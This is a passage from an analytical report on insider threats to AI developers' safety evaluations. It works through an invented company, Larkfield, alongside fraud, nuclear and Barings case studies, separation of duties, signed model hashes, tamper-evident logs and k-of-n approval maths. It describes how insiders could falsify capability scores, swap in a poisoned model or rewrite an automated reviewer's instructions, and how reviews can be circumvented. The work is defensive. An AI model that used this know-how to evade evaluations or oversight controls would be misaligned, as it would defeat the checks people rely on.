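The CERT cases also differ from a false clearance in how noticeable the damage was. Most of the organizations discovered the attack only after something in the system looked wrong or stopped working. A vengeful employee usually wants the damage to be noticed, but someone who wants a dangerous model to pass its tests needs everything to keep running normally. If a fired engineer deleted Larkfield's evaluation results, the safety team would know by the next morning, but it might never find out that he had changed three of them.

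### The British cases

In 2013 the British government agency CPNI, NPSA's predecessor, published its Insider Data Collection Study, based on more than 100 cases from public and private organizations. The study included less conspicuous offenses. Money was the most common main motive, and revenge was rare. The contrast with CERT's 84% figure for revenge shows how much the apparent motive depends on which acts researchers include.

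British guidance also has a useful category that the American sabotage research lacks. NPSA's *One Bad Apple* (2015) lists "process corruption" as a separate insider act alongside sabotage, theft and unauthorized disclosure. It means misusing an internal procedure to get a result the organization hasn't authorized, as when an official approves an application that ought to fail. Many false clearances would fit this description better than the popular idea of sabotage, because the system keeps running and the paperwork looks complete even though the decision is wrong.

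According to a summary by NPSA, 76% of the cases in the 2013 study were self-initiated, meaning that the person saw an opportunity after starting the job. Only 6% involved someone who had sought the job in order to commit the act. ACFE's hiring figures are consistent with this. Employers had run background checks on 64% of the fraudsters before hiring them, and 88% of those checks had turned up nothing worrying. Checks can't detect an intention that a person hasn't formed yet, but they can still deter people or keep out some bad candidates, who then never appear in a study of insiders.

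The 6% figure may understate the risk of infiltration at an AI developer. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to want access to the most advanced models, and a well-trained infiltrator is the kind of insider investigators are most likely to miss.

CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, also from 2013, gives a rough indication of how often organizations experience sabotage. It reproduces insider-related results from a survey by the accounting firm PwC, in which 6% of 662 respondents reported at least one case of sabotage of systems or data. The figure excludes any sabotage the respondents hadn't noticed, and the threat to a company training frontier models in 2026 may be very different.

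### Lessons from nuclear and biological facilities

Nuclear facilities are more like an AI safety team in that a single rare failure could be catastrophic, so organizations can't wait to accumulate hundreds of cases and calculate medians. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, instead looked closely at individual failures at nuclear sites and in intelligence agencies, the military, banks and bodyguard details. They drew partly on a 2011 workshop of experts from different industries. Because they chose the cases for their lessons, the guide can show that a type of failure is possible but not how often it happens.

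The first lesson from these studies is that organizations that think of their staff as an elite tend to assume insider threats happen elsewhere. Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear facilities screen people carefully and praise their loyalty, and managers can come to assume that the staff are loyal. Two bodyguards assassinated India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in 1984. Her security staff had strengthened the protection at her residence after death threats, but the officer in charge later said they had been preparing for an attack from outside and had not imagined one from inside the house. AI safety teams are small and selective, and many of their members joined because they care about the risks, so a colleague's motives may seem beyond question.

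People who see warning signs often keep quiet. In 31% of the cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, somebody else knew something of the insider's plans or activities, usually a coworker. Bunn and Sagan describe how Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had openly defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years, yet his official evaluations were all positive. Removing him would have taken a long and cumbersome process, and his superiors at one base knew that he would soon transfer to another. Researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, tested this reluctance by sending employees three increasingly direct messages modeled on real approaches by foreign recruiters. No more than 39% of the employees reported them, according to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*.

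Insiders also know how the protections work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. Larkfield's reviewer administrator could search incident reports in a similar way. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the building next door kept setting it off. An insider planning to steal material would have known which day to choose. If a developer switched off a monitor during its largest training runs to save computing power, its insiders would likewise know when they were less likely to be caught.

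Two-person rules can also fail. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The robbers kidnapped both managers' families. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The bank relied on the managers to check each other, but the kidnappings compromised both at once. At an AI developer, pressure from a boss could similarly compromise two reviewers who both report to that person.

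Many nuclear security systems guard against only one insider at a time. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, none of the nuclear security experts rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet groups committed about 10% of the crimes in a database that RAND, a research organization, compiled for the US Department of Energy. That is only about six of 62 crimes. ACFE's figure of 49% is much higher, but it includes outside accomplices and comes from a sample that favors large frauds. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the chance that two AI evaluators would collude, but together they show that planning only for a lone insider would leave out a real threat.

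The best-known case from a biological laboratory is that of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) lists a case study of him by Stern and Schouten, from the same project. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Ivins was among the experts who helped the FBI examine the powder.

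The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had sent the letters himself. It suggested that he wanted to revive support for his struggling vaccine program, and pointed to the nights he spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Investigators had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement from the government.

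If the Justice Department was right, Ivins needed no accomplice or stolen password, because his job gave him the anthrax and time alone with it. He could also advise the people looking for the culprit. A safety team could easily make the same mistake by asking the engineer who ran a suspicious test to explain what went wrong. Ivins's supposed motive, which was closer to professional devotion, doesn't fit the fraud or sabotage studies either. An AI safety team would normally regard such devotion as a reason to trust someone. A panel of behavioral experts later found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have learned of it from his medical records. But the panel already knew whom to look at, unlike the investigators who suspected Hatfill.

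### Which findings apply to an AI safety team

Findings about access and authority from fraud and insider-threat studies apply better to AI developers than findings about motives and losses. An AI developer's permission systems and chains of command work much like those of other companies, but people who might want to corrupt a safety evaluation could have very different aims from embezzlers or fired administrators.

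| Finding | Source | Carries over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders exploit old accounts, shared passwords and unchecked code changes | Keeney and colleagues; Moore and colleagues | Yes | Safety evaluations run on the same kinds of computer systems, with similar permissions |
| Frauds by executives last longer than those by junior staff | ACFE | Yes, though not the exact durations | Senior people can influence reviewers and explain away odd behavior in any company |
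| Missing controls, overrides and weak review are the main weaknesses | ACFE | Yes, as a list of things to check | The percentages come from thefts and from examiners' judgments after the event |
| Most insiders form the intention after they are hired | NPSA | Mostly | People change in any job, but frontier models may attract more infiltrators than the organizations in the study did |
| Elite organizations underestimate their own staff | Bunn and Sagan | Probably | Safety teams are also selective and close-knit, although the evidence is a set of chosen cases |
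| One threat can defeat a two-person rule | Bunn and Sagan | Yes, as a possibility | Two evaluators can share a manager or face the same coercion; the case does not show how often this happens |
| Frauds by groups cost more than frauds by individuals | ACFE | Weakly | A single false score may be enough to clear a dangerous model, and the harm does not depend on how many people share the proceeds |
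| Revenge after a firing or demotion is the usual motive | Keeney and colleagues | Weakly | The study selected destructive acts; someone who falsifies a safety test may be ambitious, ideological or under pressure |
| Saboteurs worry their colleagues beforehand | Moore and colleagues | Weakly | There is no comparison with honest employees, many of whom show the same signs |
| Organizations notice sabotage when a system fails | Keeney and colleagues | Hardly at all | A false clearance leaves the system running and produces the result that many people were hoping for |

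## Dividing safety duties so that no one can act and conceal

An AI developer can't reliably predict which employee might corrupt a safety evaluation, but it can limit what each employee can do alone. Accountants have long dealt with the same problem, usually by giving four jobs to different people: authorizing a payment, holding the money, recording the transaction, and reconciling the records with the money on hand. No one who can take the money can also change the books to hide the theft. US government managers follow a version of this rule, set out in the Government Accountability Office's manual *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025).

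Reconciliation is probably the easiest of the four duties to neglect, because nothing visibly goes wrong when it stops. But barring a cashier from editing the books does little good if nobody checks the cash against them.

### How the rule came to computing

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One, which they credit to R. Needham, is "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

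Requiring two people to approve an action is much less useful if one person can control both approvals. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how someone would find out whether a user named O'Hara could open a file. Checking O'Hara's own permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the list of people with permission, or change who controls that list, and so on. Similarly, if a developer requires two signatures for a release but lets one administrator appoint the signatories, that administrator effectively controls both signatures. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that all users depend on. If both signatories log in through the same system, whoever runs that system may be able to sign as either of them.

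In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson applied the accounting rule to business software. They argued that military security models, which concentrated on secrecy, were not enough for companies that mainly wanted to prevent fraud and errors in their records. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) explains the role of separation of duties. A computer usually can't check directly that a record matches the thing it describes. A purchasing database, for instance, can't confirm that the goods are in the warehouse. If different people order the goods, confirm their arrival and pay for them, each has a chance to notice a false entry by the others. The problem is worse in safety evaluations, where neither a database nor a person who sees only the score can tell whether 12% reflects what the model can do.

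Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Under static separation, each job belongs to a fixed role. In Nash and Poland's example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them, and supervisors authorize payment. Dynamic separation lets one person do different jobs, but never two on the same item. A purchasing officer can enter an invoice, as long as somebody else verifies it. Nash and Poland thought this was closer to how real offices worked.

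Dynamic separation would suit Larkfield, the invented developer, which has only five evaluation engineers. If it permanently divided them into designers, runners and scorers, at least one job would have only one person, and that person's vacation could stop the work. With dynamic separation, any three of the five can handle a test, each doing one job.

The software then has to record who did each step. Nash and Poland proposed giving each item a label with a space for every type of step. When someone completes a step, the computer enters their name in the space and blocks them from doing any other step on that item. If the data later changes, the computer clears the names for the affected steps. At Larkfield, changing the questions after a test would clear the names of the runner and the scorer, and both steps would have to happen again.

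### Dividing the work of an evaluation

Larkfield could split a dangerous-capability evaluation into six jobs. One engineer designs the test, choosing the questions, the version of the model, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts and the pass mark. A second engineer runs it. A third judges the result by calculating the score from the model's raw answers and reading some of them. Someone outside the safety team approves the release, and a separate logging team keeps the records. An auditor later picks a few finished evaluations and traces them back to the original plan.

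A test score can't be checked against something like a cash balance, so Larkfield has to create a second record, starting before anyone knows the result. The designer can enter the plan in the log in advance and number each run, as companies number their checks, so that a missing one stands out. If run 47 has no result, someone has to explain why. The test machine can also send the model's answers straight to the logging team's storage, so that the engineer running the test can't remove the worst ones first.

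The table below applies the same approach to the eight acts in Larkfield's authority table.

| Act | Who could act and hide it | New division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a dangerous-capability test | Each evaluation engineer | Three engineers design, run and score it; the logging team stores the raw answers | Gap closes |
| Declare a model safe to release | Head of safety | Head of safety recommends; a release officer outside her department approves; the logging team keeps the record; internal auditors investigate | Gap closes |
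| Loosen a classifier's blocking threshold | No one | A second safeguards engineer must also approve | No gap before; a colleague can now stop the change as well as discover it |
| Exempt a customer from a classifier | Safeguards lead | Safeguards lead proposes; security team approves; the logging team keeps the history | Gap closes |
| Close an incident report | Automated reviewer; its administrator | The person who filed the report gets a notice and can appeal to the security team, which also reads a sample of closed reports | Gap narrows |
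| Accept a change to the evaluation code | Automated reviewer; its administrator | A second engineer must approve; the automated reviewer only comments | Gap closes |
| Change the reviewer's instructions | Reviewer's administrator | Administrator proposes; a safety engineer approves; the logging team keeps the history | Gap closes |
| Copy a model's weights | No one | No change | No gap before |

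The gap for incident reports narrows but remains, because the reviewer still closes most of them without a human reading them. If the security team reads a random tenth of the closed reports, it has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular one. Sampling works better against broad changes. If the administrator raised the threshold so that the reviewer closed 40 extra reports a week, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. The notices help with single reports, since the engineer who reported missing test results would learn that the reviewer had dismissed the problem.

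The changes also concentrate new power in the logging team, which now has a part in half of the new divisions, so no member should be able to delete a record alone. The head of infrastructure can still give anyone any permission, which would undo many of the divisions in the table. Larkfield needs to add a ninth row to the table for granting permissions, with an approver from outside the infrastructure department. Even then, two people could get around a division by working together, and the chief executive might overrule everyone.

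### Building the division into the systems

A rule that two people must approve each change is weak if the computer accepts a change from one person acting alone. SLSA's *Source*, part of a software security standard, describes how to enforce two-party review. An engineer proposes a change, the system shows a colleague the exact differences, and the change takes effect only after the colleague approves it. If the engineer edits the proposal after approval, the colleague has to review it again. Approval for one part of the codebase doesn't carry over to another.

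Larkfield should apply the same process to its classifier thresholds, exemption list and system prompts, since changing a setting can do as much harm as changing code. The running systems should also reject any setting that hasn't passed review. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but someone got around it.

SLSA allows an organization to exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that moves code between repositories, from two-party review only if no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. Under Larkfield's old arrangement, its automated reviewer wouldn't have qualified, because the reviewer's administrator could rewrite its instructions alone.

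Signed checkpoints let a developer confirm that the model it tested is the one it releases. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about swap attacks, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. To prevent this, a program calculates a hash of the weights when training ends, a short string that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed. The training lead signs the hash with a private digital key. The evaluation system recalculates the hash from the copy it loads and attaches it to the results. The head of safety and the release officer both sign that same hash, and the company's servers will not run a model without their signatures. The servers should repeat the check periodically, because someone could swap the model after release.

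The signatures protect only what the hash covers. If it covers the weights but not the system prompt and classifier settings, an engineer could change those without invalidating the signatures. Signing also can't help if someone poisoned the training data, since everyone would be signing a poisoned model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change too often during training to have a stable hash, and that storing a full record of every step would probably take too much space.

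Logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computers could rely on records of tampering, because a clever attacker could erase them. Keeping the logs on separate machines run by a separate team makes this harder. Each entry can contain a hash of the previous one, so that anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later ones to hide the change. The log's administrator might be able to do that, so somebody else should regularly save a copy of the latest hash. Write-once storage, which physically prevents changes, is another option.

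The US standards agency NIST advises having different people control access and audits (*NIST 800-53 AC-5*, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense). An optional NIST rule also requires two people to approve deleting or moving audit records (*Dual Authorization*, Tenable).

Some acts, such as signing a release or decrypting a model's weights, depend on a single digital key. A company can split the key so that no one person has it, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. It gives each officer one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, so two officers can work out that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. An officer with one point can't, because lines through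 that point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

A key split among officers is vulnerable when they combine their shares, because whoever controls the computer they use could copy the full key. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each officer's device produce part of a signature. The parts combine into a valid signature without the full key ever existing in one place.

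Finally, someone has to be able to act quickly in an emergency. NIST's two-person approval rule, as given in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, includes a warning to consider the risk when people need to respond immediately. If a classifier fails at 3 a.m., an engineer could request emergency access that expires after an hour. The system would alert the security team at once and record every command in the outside log. The next day, someone other than the engineer would review the changes and either approve or reverse them.

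Larkfield could also let one person tighten a safeguard but require two to loosen it. The engineer at 3 a.m. could take a dangerous model offline without waiting for anyone. A saboteur could misuse this power to block a safe model, but two people could restore it.

### What went wrong at Barings

The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, shows the danger of letting one person control both an activity and its records. In 1992, Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of the bank's futures business in Singapore. Barings authorized him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, a strategy it considered low-risk. He also made large unauthorized bets on Japanese stocks and bonds, and lost money on them.

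Leeson also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. According to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*, he had developed and installed its system himself. *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995) draws on a confidential report for the bank's administrators to describe how he hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. The office normally sent one copy of each customer statement to the customer and kept the other. For account 88888, Leeson told his staff to shred the office copy and give him the customer's. At the end of each month, he apparently used fictitious entries to make the account's debt look small, then reversed them.

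Leeson couldn't hide his need for cash, because futures exchanges require traders to deposit money against possible losses and he had to keep asking the bank's London office for more. That office calculated how much the bank's clients in Singapore needed, but nobody fully reconciled that figure with the money it sent. The table compares the unexplained difference, from the administrators' report, with the losses that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, gave Parliament after the official inquiry (Hansard, 1995).

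| Date | Hidden losses | Money London could not reconcile |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | More than £20 million | £22 million |
| End of 1994 | More than £200 million | £120 million |
| Late February 1995 | £827 million | £306 million |

The unexplained £22 million at the end of 1993 didn't match the losses exactly, but anyone who had investigated it would have had a good chance of finding account 88888. Barings staff in London assumed the money was for another Barings company, which in fact got its funding elsewhere.

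Giving the back office to someone else in Singapore might not have been enough, because Leeson ran the whole office and staff had already followed his instructions to shred statements. The back office needed a head who didn't report to him. A full reconciliation in London would probably have been a stronger check, because Leeson didn't control the bank's own record of the cash it had sent. London may also have had information beyond that record. The Singapore government's investigators, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, found that Baring Securities received details of the payments that the exchange demanded every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

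Barings also had several warnings, including an August 1994 internal audit report that recommended Leeson give up the back office. The Independent reported that the audit called his dual role a "significant general risk", but that managers didn't want to upset his apparently profitable trading. Barings never made the change. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that the losses were still smaller than the group's recorded capital of about £350 million at the end of 1994, so the bank might have survived if it had discovered them then.

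Around the turn of the year, executives worried about the unexplained money finally ordered a reconciliation and gave the job to Leeson and Simon Jones, a director of the Singapore business. A disciplinary tribunal later held Jones ultimately responsible for reviewing that business's internal controls and ordered him to pay £5,000 in costs (Accountancy Age, *JDS reprimands Barings' FD*, 2002). The executives also asked a colleague to go to Singapore to supervise the back office, but he declined. In January, officials at the Singapore exchange repeatedly warned Barings about the size of the payments it faced.

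The outside auditors missed the problem too. They judged the Singapore controls satisfactory, and when they asked about one of Leeson's fictitious entries, someone showed them a false confirmation. Yet once Leeson disappeared in February, managers found account 88888 within hours, according to The Independent's coverage of the Singapore report.

### What separation costs

Reviews take up engineers' time and delay changes. If Larkfield's five evaluation engineers had to review 60 changes a week at 20 minutes each, they would spend 20 hours on it, a tenth of their combined working time. The delay may be worse, because a change can wait a day for its 20-minute review. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the protections they recommend slow developers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

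People also get around rules that are too slow. Nash and Poland noted that an office might have only one authorized person present at lunchtime, and that staff would borrow passwords if the rules stopped the work. They suggested letting a colleague redo an earlier step and take responsibility for it, which would free the authorized person to do the later one. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise wanted protections to be easy enough that people would routinely use them correctly.

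A reviewer who approves a 2,000-line change in ten seconds leaves the same signature as one who spends an hour on it. Requiring a second approval for everything would probably make hasty approvals more common. Larkfield would do better to reserve two-person review for the acts in its table and keep each change small enough to read.

Adding people to a task can make each of them feel less responsible. At Barings, Leeson nominally reported to several managers, but nobody took responsibility for supervising him. A second signature could have the same effect if each signer assumes the other has checked. Larkfield can reduce this risk by specifying what each signer vouches for. For example, the scorer could vouch that the score follows from the raw answers, and the release officer could vouch that the model met the pass mark in the original plan.

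The hardest problem with dividing duties may be the shortage of experts. Larkfield might have only two people who know enough virology to judge a bioweapons test, and they shouldn't spend their time on work that others can do. An engineer who knows no virology can run the test and recalculate a numerical score, leaving one expert to design the questions and the other to interpret the answers. But if Larkfield divides the work too finely, the few people who understand the whole evaluation will gain power over everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about dividing the work of filtering training data.

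### One team, two teams or an outside verifier

A developer can separate duties within one safety team, set up a second team to challenge the first, or bring in a verifier from outside the company. There is little direct evidence about which works best at AI developers, so the choice depends mostly on how often the company makes the decision in question and whose interests might corrupt it.

Separation within one team is best for frequent decisions, such as code changes and classifier settings, because it is the cheapest arrangement and colleagues already understand each other's work. Its main weakness is that a single influence, such as pressure from a shared manager, can compromise the designer, runner and scorer together. At a company as small as Larkfield, the release officer and the logging team should therefore report to someone other than that manager.

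Two rival teams are more useful when the result depends on skill and judgment. An engineer following an approved plan can still produce a low score through poor prompting, and a colleague who recalculates the score won't notice. A second team, whose managers reward it for finding abilities the first team missed, could try to get a higher score from the same model. Nash and Poland describe a simpler form of this separation in a handheld device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. Each instruction needed approval from one authorizing officer on a Green team and one on a Yellow team.

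Rival teams need twice as many experts, which Larkfield probably couldn't afford for every test. They may also exaggerate dangers to win credit, so someone has to check high scores as well as low ones. If both teams use the same test questions and the same AI grader, they could make the same mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees use AI systems from different developers to check each other's work, and rival evaluation teams could do the same with their graders.

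An outside verifier is most useful when the company's leaders have a strong interest in the outcome, as with the release of a major new model. The verifier's staff don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, although they may still depend on the company for future contracts. Outsiders are usually too slow to approve daily changes, and a developer may hesitate to give them access to its most sensitive models and tests.

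The verifier also needs evidence that hasn't passed through the people it is checking. At Barings, the auditors questioned a fictitious debt and accepted false paperwork as proof. An AI verifier that receives only a finished report could be deceived in much the same way. It should get the raw answers directly from the logging team, confirm that the hash matches the model the company plans to release, and run some tests of its own choosing.

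## Deciding how many people must agree

After separating duties, a developer still has to decide how many people must approve each act. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, *n* people have the right to approve and any *k* of them are enough. If Larkfield names five release approvers and requires three to agree, *k* is three and *n* is five. The collusion threshold is then also three, unless someone can get around the rule.

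### The chance that enough approvers are corrupt

Suppose each of the five approvers has a 1% chance of being corrupt, meaning that they would knowingly approve a dangerous model. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure. If one person's corruption makes nobody else's more likely, the chance that at least *k* of *n* are corrupt is

P = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

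where *p* is each person's risk and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people from *n*.

Five people form ten possible pairs, and the probability that both members of a given pair are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. With ten pairs, the risk under a two-person rule is about 0.1%. The exact formula, which accounts for overlap between pairs, gives 0.098%. Five people also form ten possible trios, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being entirely corrupt, so the risk under a three-person rule is about 0.001%.

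| Rule | Enough corrupt approvers to clear a model | The same, with a 0.1% common cause | People needed to block | Enough corrupt approvers to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 1.1% | 1 | 1% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.098% | 0.198% | 4 | Under 0.00001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% | 3 | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | Under 0.00001% | 0.100% | 2 | 0.098% |
| 5 of 5 | Under 0.00001% | 0.100% | 1 | 4.9% |

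The risk depends on the size of the pool as well as the number of signatures. If two people must agree and only two are eligible, the risk is 0.01%. With ten eligible people it rises to 0.43%, because there are 45 possible pairs and an insider can look for one that will agree. Larkfield can avoid most of this increase by having the system pick two approvers at random for each request. A refusal should stay attached to the request so that the proposer can't keep asking until somebody says yes.

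The third column of the table adds a common cause, an event such as a threat from a shared manager, with a 0.1% chance of corrupting all five approvers at once. If *c* is the chance of the common cause, the total risk is *c* + (1 − *c*) × P. Without the common cause, going from two approvals to three cuts the risk about a hundredfold. With it, the third approval only halves the risk, and a fourth barely reduces it further.

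Larkfield would gain more by reducing the common-cause risk. If choosing approvers from different departments lowered *c* to 0.01%, the risk would be 0.108% with two approvals and 0.011% with three, so a third approval would again be worth requiring.

If all five approvers rely on the same false report, it can make them fail together, as a common cause would, without corrupting anyone. At least some of them therefore need the raw answers from the logging team.

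### Letting one person stop a model

If a decision requires *k* approvals from *n* people, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by withholding theirs. Three of Larkfield's five approvers could block a release under a 3-of-5 rule, but one could do so under a unanimous rule. If each approver has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 4.9%. Ordinary absences would be a much more frequent problem. If each approver is unavailable on 10% of days, Larkfield would be missing at least one on 41% of days, but it would have fewer than three on less than 1% of days.

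One person should be able to stop a running model, just as one person can tighten a safeguard, even if releasing the model takes three. If a stop required three of five people to agree, three who were corrupt or merely frightened could keep a dangerous model in use. If any one of them can stop it, all five would have to fail. Larkfield can also usually recover from a needless three-day pause, but it can't recall a cyberattack or a set of published weights.

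A stop can still do damage, especially if customers depend on the model. Where possible, it should return the system to the last approved version instead of shutting everything down.

Larkfield could limit abuse by letting each person stop a model for only 72 hours. The person would have to record a reason, and the system would alert the security team and the other approvers. Within that time, the approvers would vote again under the release rule. If three of the five were satisfied, the model would resume, and the same person couldn't stop it again without new evidence or a second person's support. This would limit the delay a lone saboteur could cause to three days.

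Larkfield shouldn't punish people for honest stops that turn out to be unnecessary, or nobody will risk using the power. But it should still count them, because staff can learn to ignore alarms after a run of false ones, and a saboteur who wanted a dangerous model released might cause some deliberately.

### How an insider might recruit accomplices

The table assumes that each approver is already either corrupt or honest, but an insider who is short of votes can also try to recruit colleagues. Suppose a colleague who is approached has a 5% chance of accepting, a 50% chance of reporting the approach, and a 45% chance of refusing but keeping quiet. After a quiet refusal, the insider can ask someone else. The chance that someone accepts before anyone reports the insider is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.45² × 0.05 + …, which equals 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

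To gain *m* accomplices, an insider must recruit *m* people before anyone reports the attempt. The probability of this is (0.05/0.55)^*m*, or about 0.8% for two accomplices. If the insider is an approver who already has one vote, raising the number of required approvals from two to three would make recruitment 11 times less likely to succeed.

These inputs are invented, and the model assumes that the people the insider approaches all respond in the same way and don't influence each other. It also assumes an unlimited supply of colleagues, but having only four to ask lowers the chance of finding one accomplice only slightly, from 9.1% to 8.7%. The reporting rate matters much more, and 50% may be optimistic, because most employees in MITRE's experiment didn't report the fake recruiters.

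Friends are likely to respond differently. If a friend had a 30% chance of accepting and only a 5% chance of reporting, the insider would find one accomplice 86% of the time and two 73%. Rank could matter even more, because a manager can ask for a signature without admitting anything is wrong. A junior approver who hears that "the board has already settled this" may not realize there is anything to report.

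Managers can also build this kind of loyalty unintentionally. In a study by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants reported their own performance on a task and could cheat for money, while a leader chose whether to check the reports. Participants considered leaders who checked less often more moral and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. People may therefore like and trust an approver who approves everything, and find it hard to refuse if that approver later asks for a favor.

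Trust between accomplices is harder to establish when they can betray each other. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, with groups of six people over 30 rounds. Two players could cooperate to cheat the experimenters, but each could also double-cross the other. Cheating partnerships worked better when everyone could see everyone else's past reports. With less information, players betrayed each other more. People who had cheated when alone were also less trustworthy partners, so the colleague most willing to join a plot may be a poor choice of accomplice.

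A developer can make accomplices trust each other less by offering leniency to the first one who confesses. Leib, a researcher on ethical decision-making, suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing when they come forward. Expecting to be exposed can also deter people from wrongdoing in the first place. In an experiment with 2,506 participants in nine countries, *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because people thought the monitor would expose it.

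### What experiments on joint corruption found

Laboratory experiments give some evidence on whether a second person really makes cheating harder. In several of them, the second person made it easier.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, put participants in Germany into pairs. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number too. If the reports matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise, neither got anything. Honest players would match 16.7% of the time. Over 20 rounds, the 20 pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rolled both dice alone.

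How the players were paid made a large difference. When player B received a fixed €1 per round, matches fell to about 42%. Fixing player A's pay had almost the same effect, although only B could turn A's number into a match. But some B players still lied when only their partner could gain. A follow-up experiment in Britain found similar levels of lying, and doubling the payoffs didn't change them.

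Players also took cues from their partners. In five pairs, player A reported a six in every round, and player B reported a match in every round. Player B did so in only five of the other 15 pairs. Weisel and Shalvi interpret one partner's obvious lying as an invitation for the other to lie. It would be sensible for an AI developer to pay release approvers the same whether or not a model launches, and to hide each approver's verdict from the others until all have recorded one.

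The experiment isn't a close match for a safety decision, because the lies cost only the experimenters money. *Collaborative dishonesty*, a meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants, found more joint dishonesty when the financial incentives were high, when no third party suffered, and in laboratory rather than field studies. An approver who believes that a model could help someone start an epidemic may be less willing than a student playing for a few euros to go along with a colleague.

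*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested two-person approval more directly, with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send money to an official, and the experimenter tripled it. If the official kept the money, they could then do the briber a favor that cost the public more than the briber and official gained. In some sessions, the medical charity Doctors Without Borders stood in for the public and lost part of a donation. With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals succeeded.

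Other participants played with two officials who decided together, and either could veto the deal. The deal failed if they still disagreed after two votes and a one-minute online chat. If each official had independently accepted a quarter of the deals, both would have accepted only about 6%. Instead, 47% succeeded when each official received the full tripled bribe and 42% when they had to share it.

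Schikora attributes the increase to how pairs reasoned: in their chat messages, arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the public. But the game may exaggerate the effect. Officials could also keep the bribe without doing the favor, which would discourage further bribes over the ten rounds, and pairs seem to have been better at seeing that a long-term partnership with the briber paid more. The second official also received a bribe automatically, whereas an insider at an AI developer would have to find a way to reward each approver without attracting attention.

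Communication may explain why some experiments on the two-person rule disagree. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) describes an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, published online earlier the same year, in which two people on the briber's side both had to agree to pay and couldn't communicate. The rule reduced bribery when participants played repeatedly but had no effect when they played a single round.

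Horten then tested the effect of a chat between two officials. Without a chat, each official accepted about half the bribes, and both accepted the same bribe 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently. A 30-second chat left individual acceptance almost unchanged, at 52%, but raised joint acceptance to 41%. This was a student project whose 177 participants received snacks instead of money, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it shows how a conversation can invalidate the calculation behind a two-person rule, which assumes that the two people decide independently.

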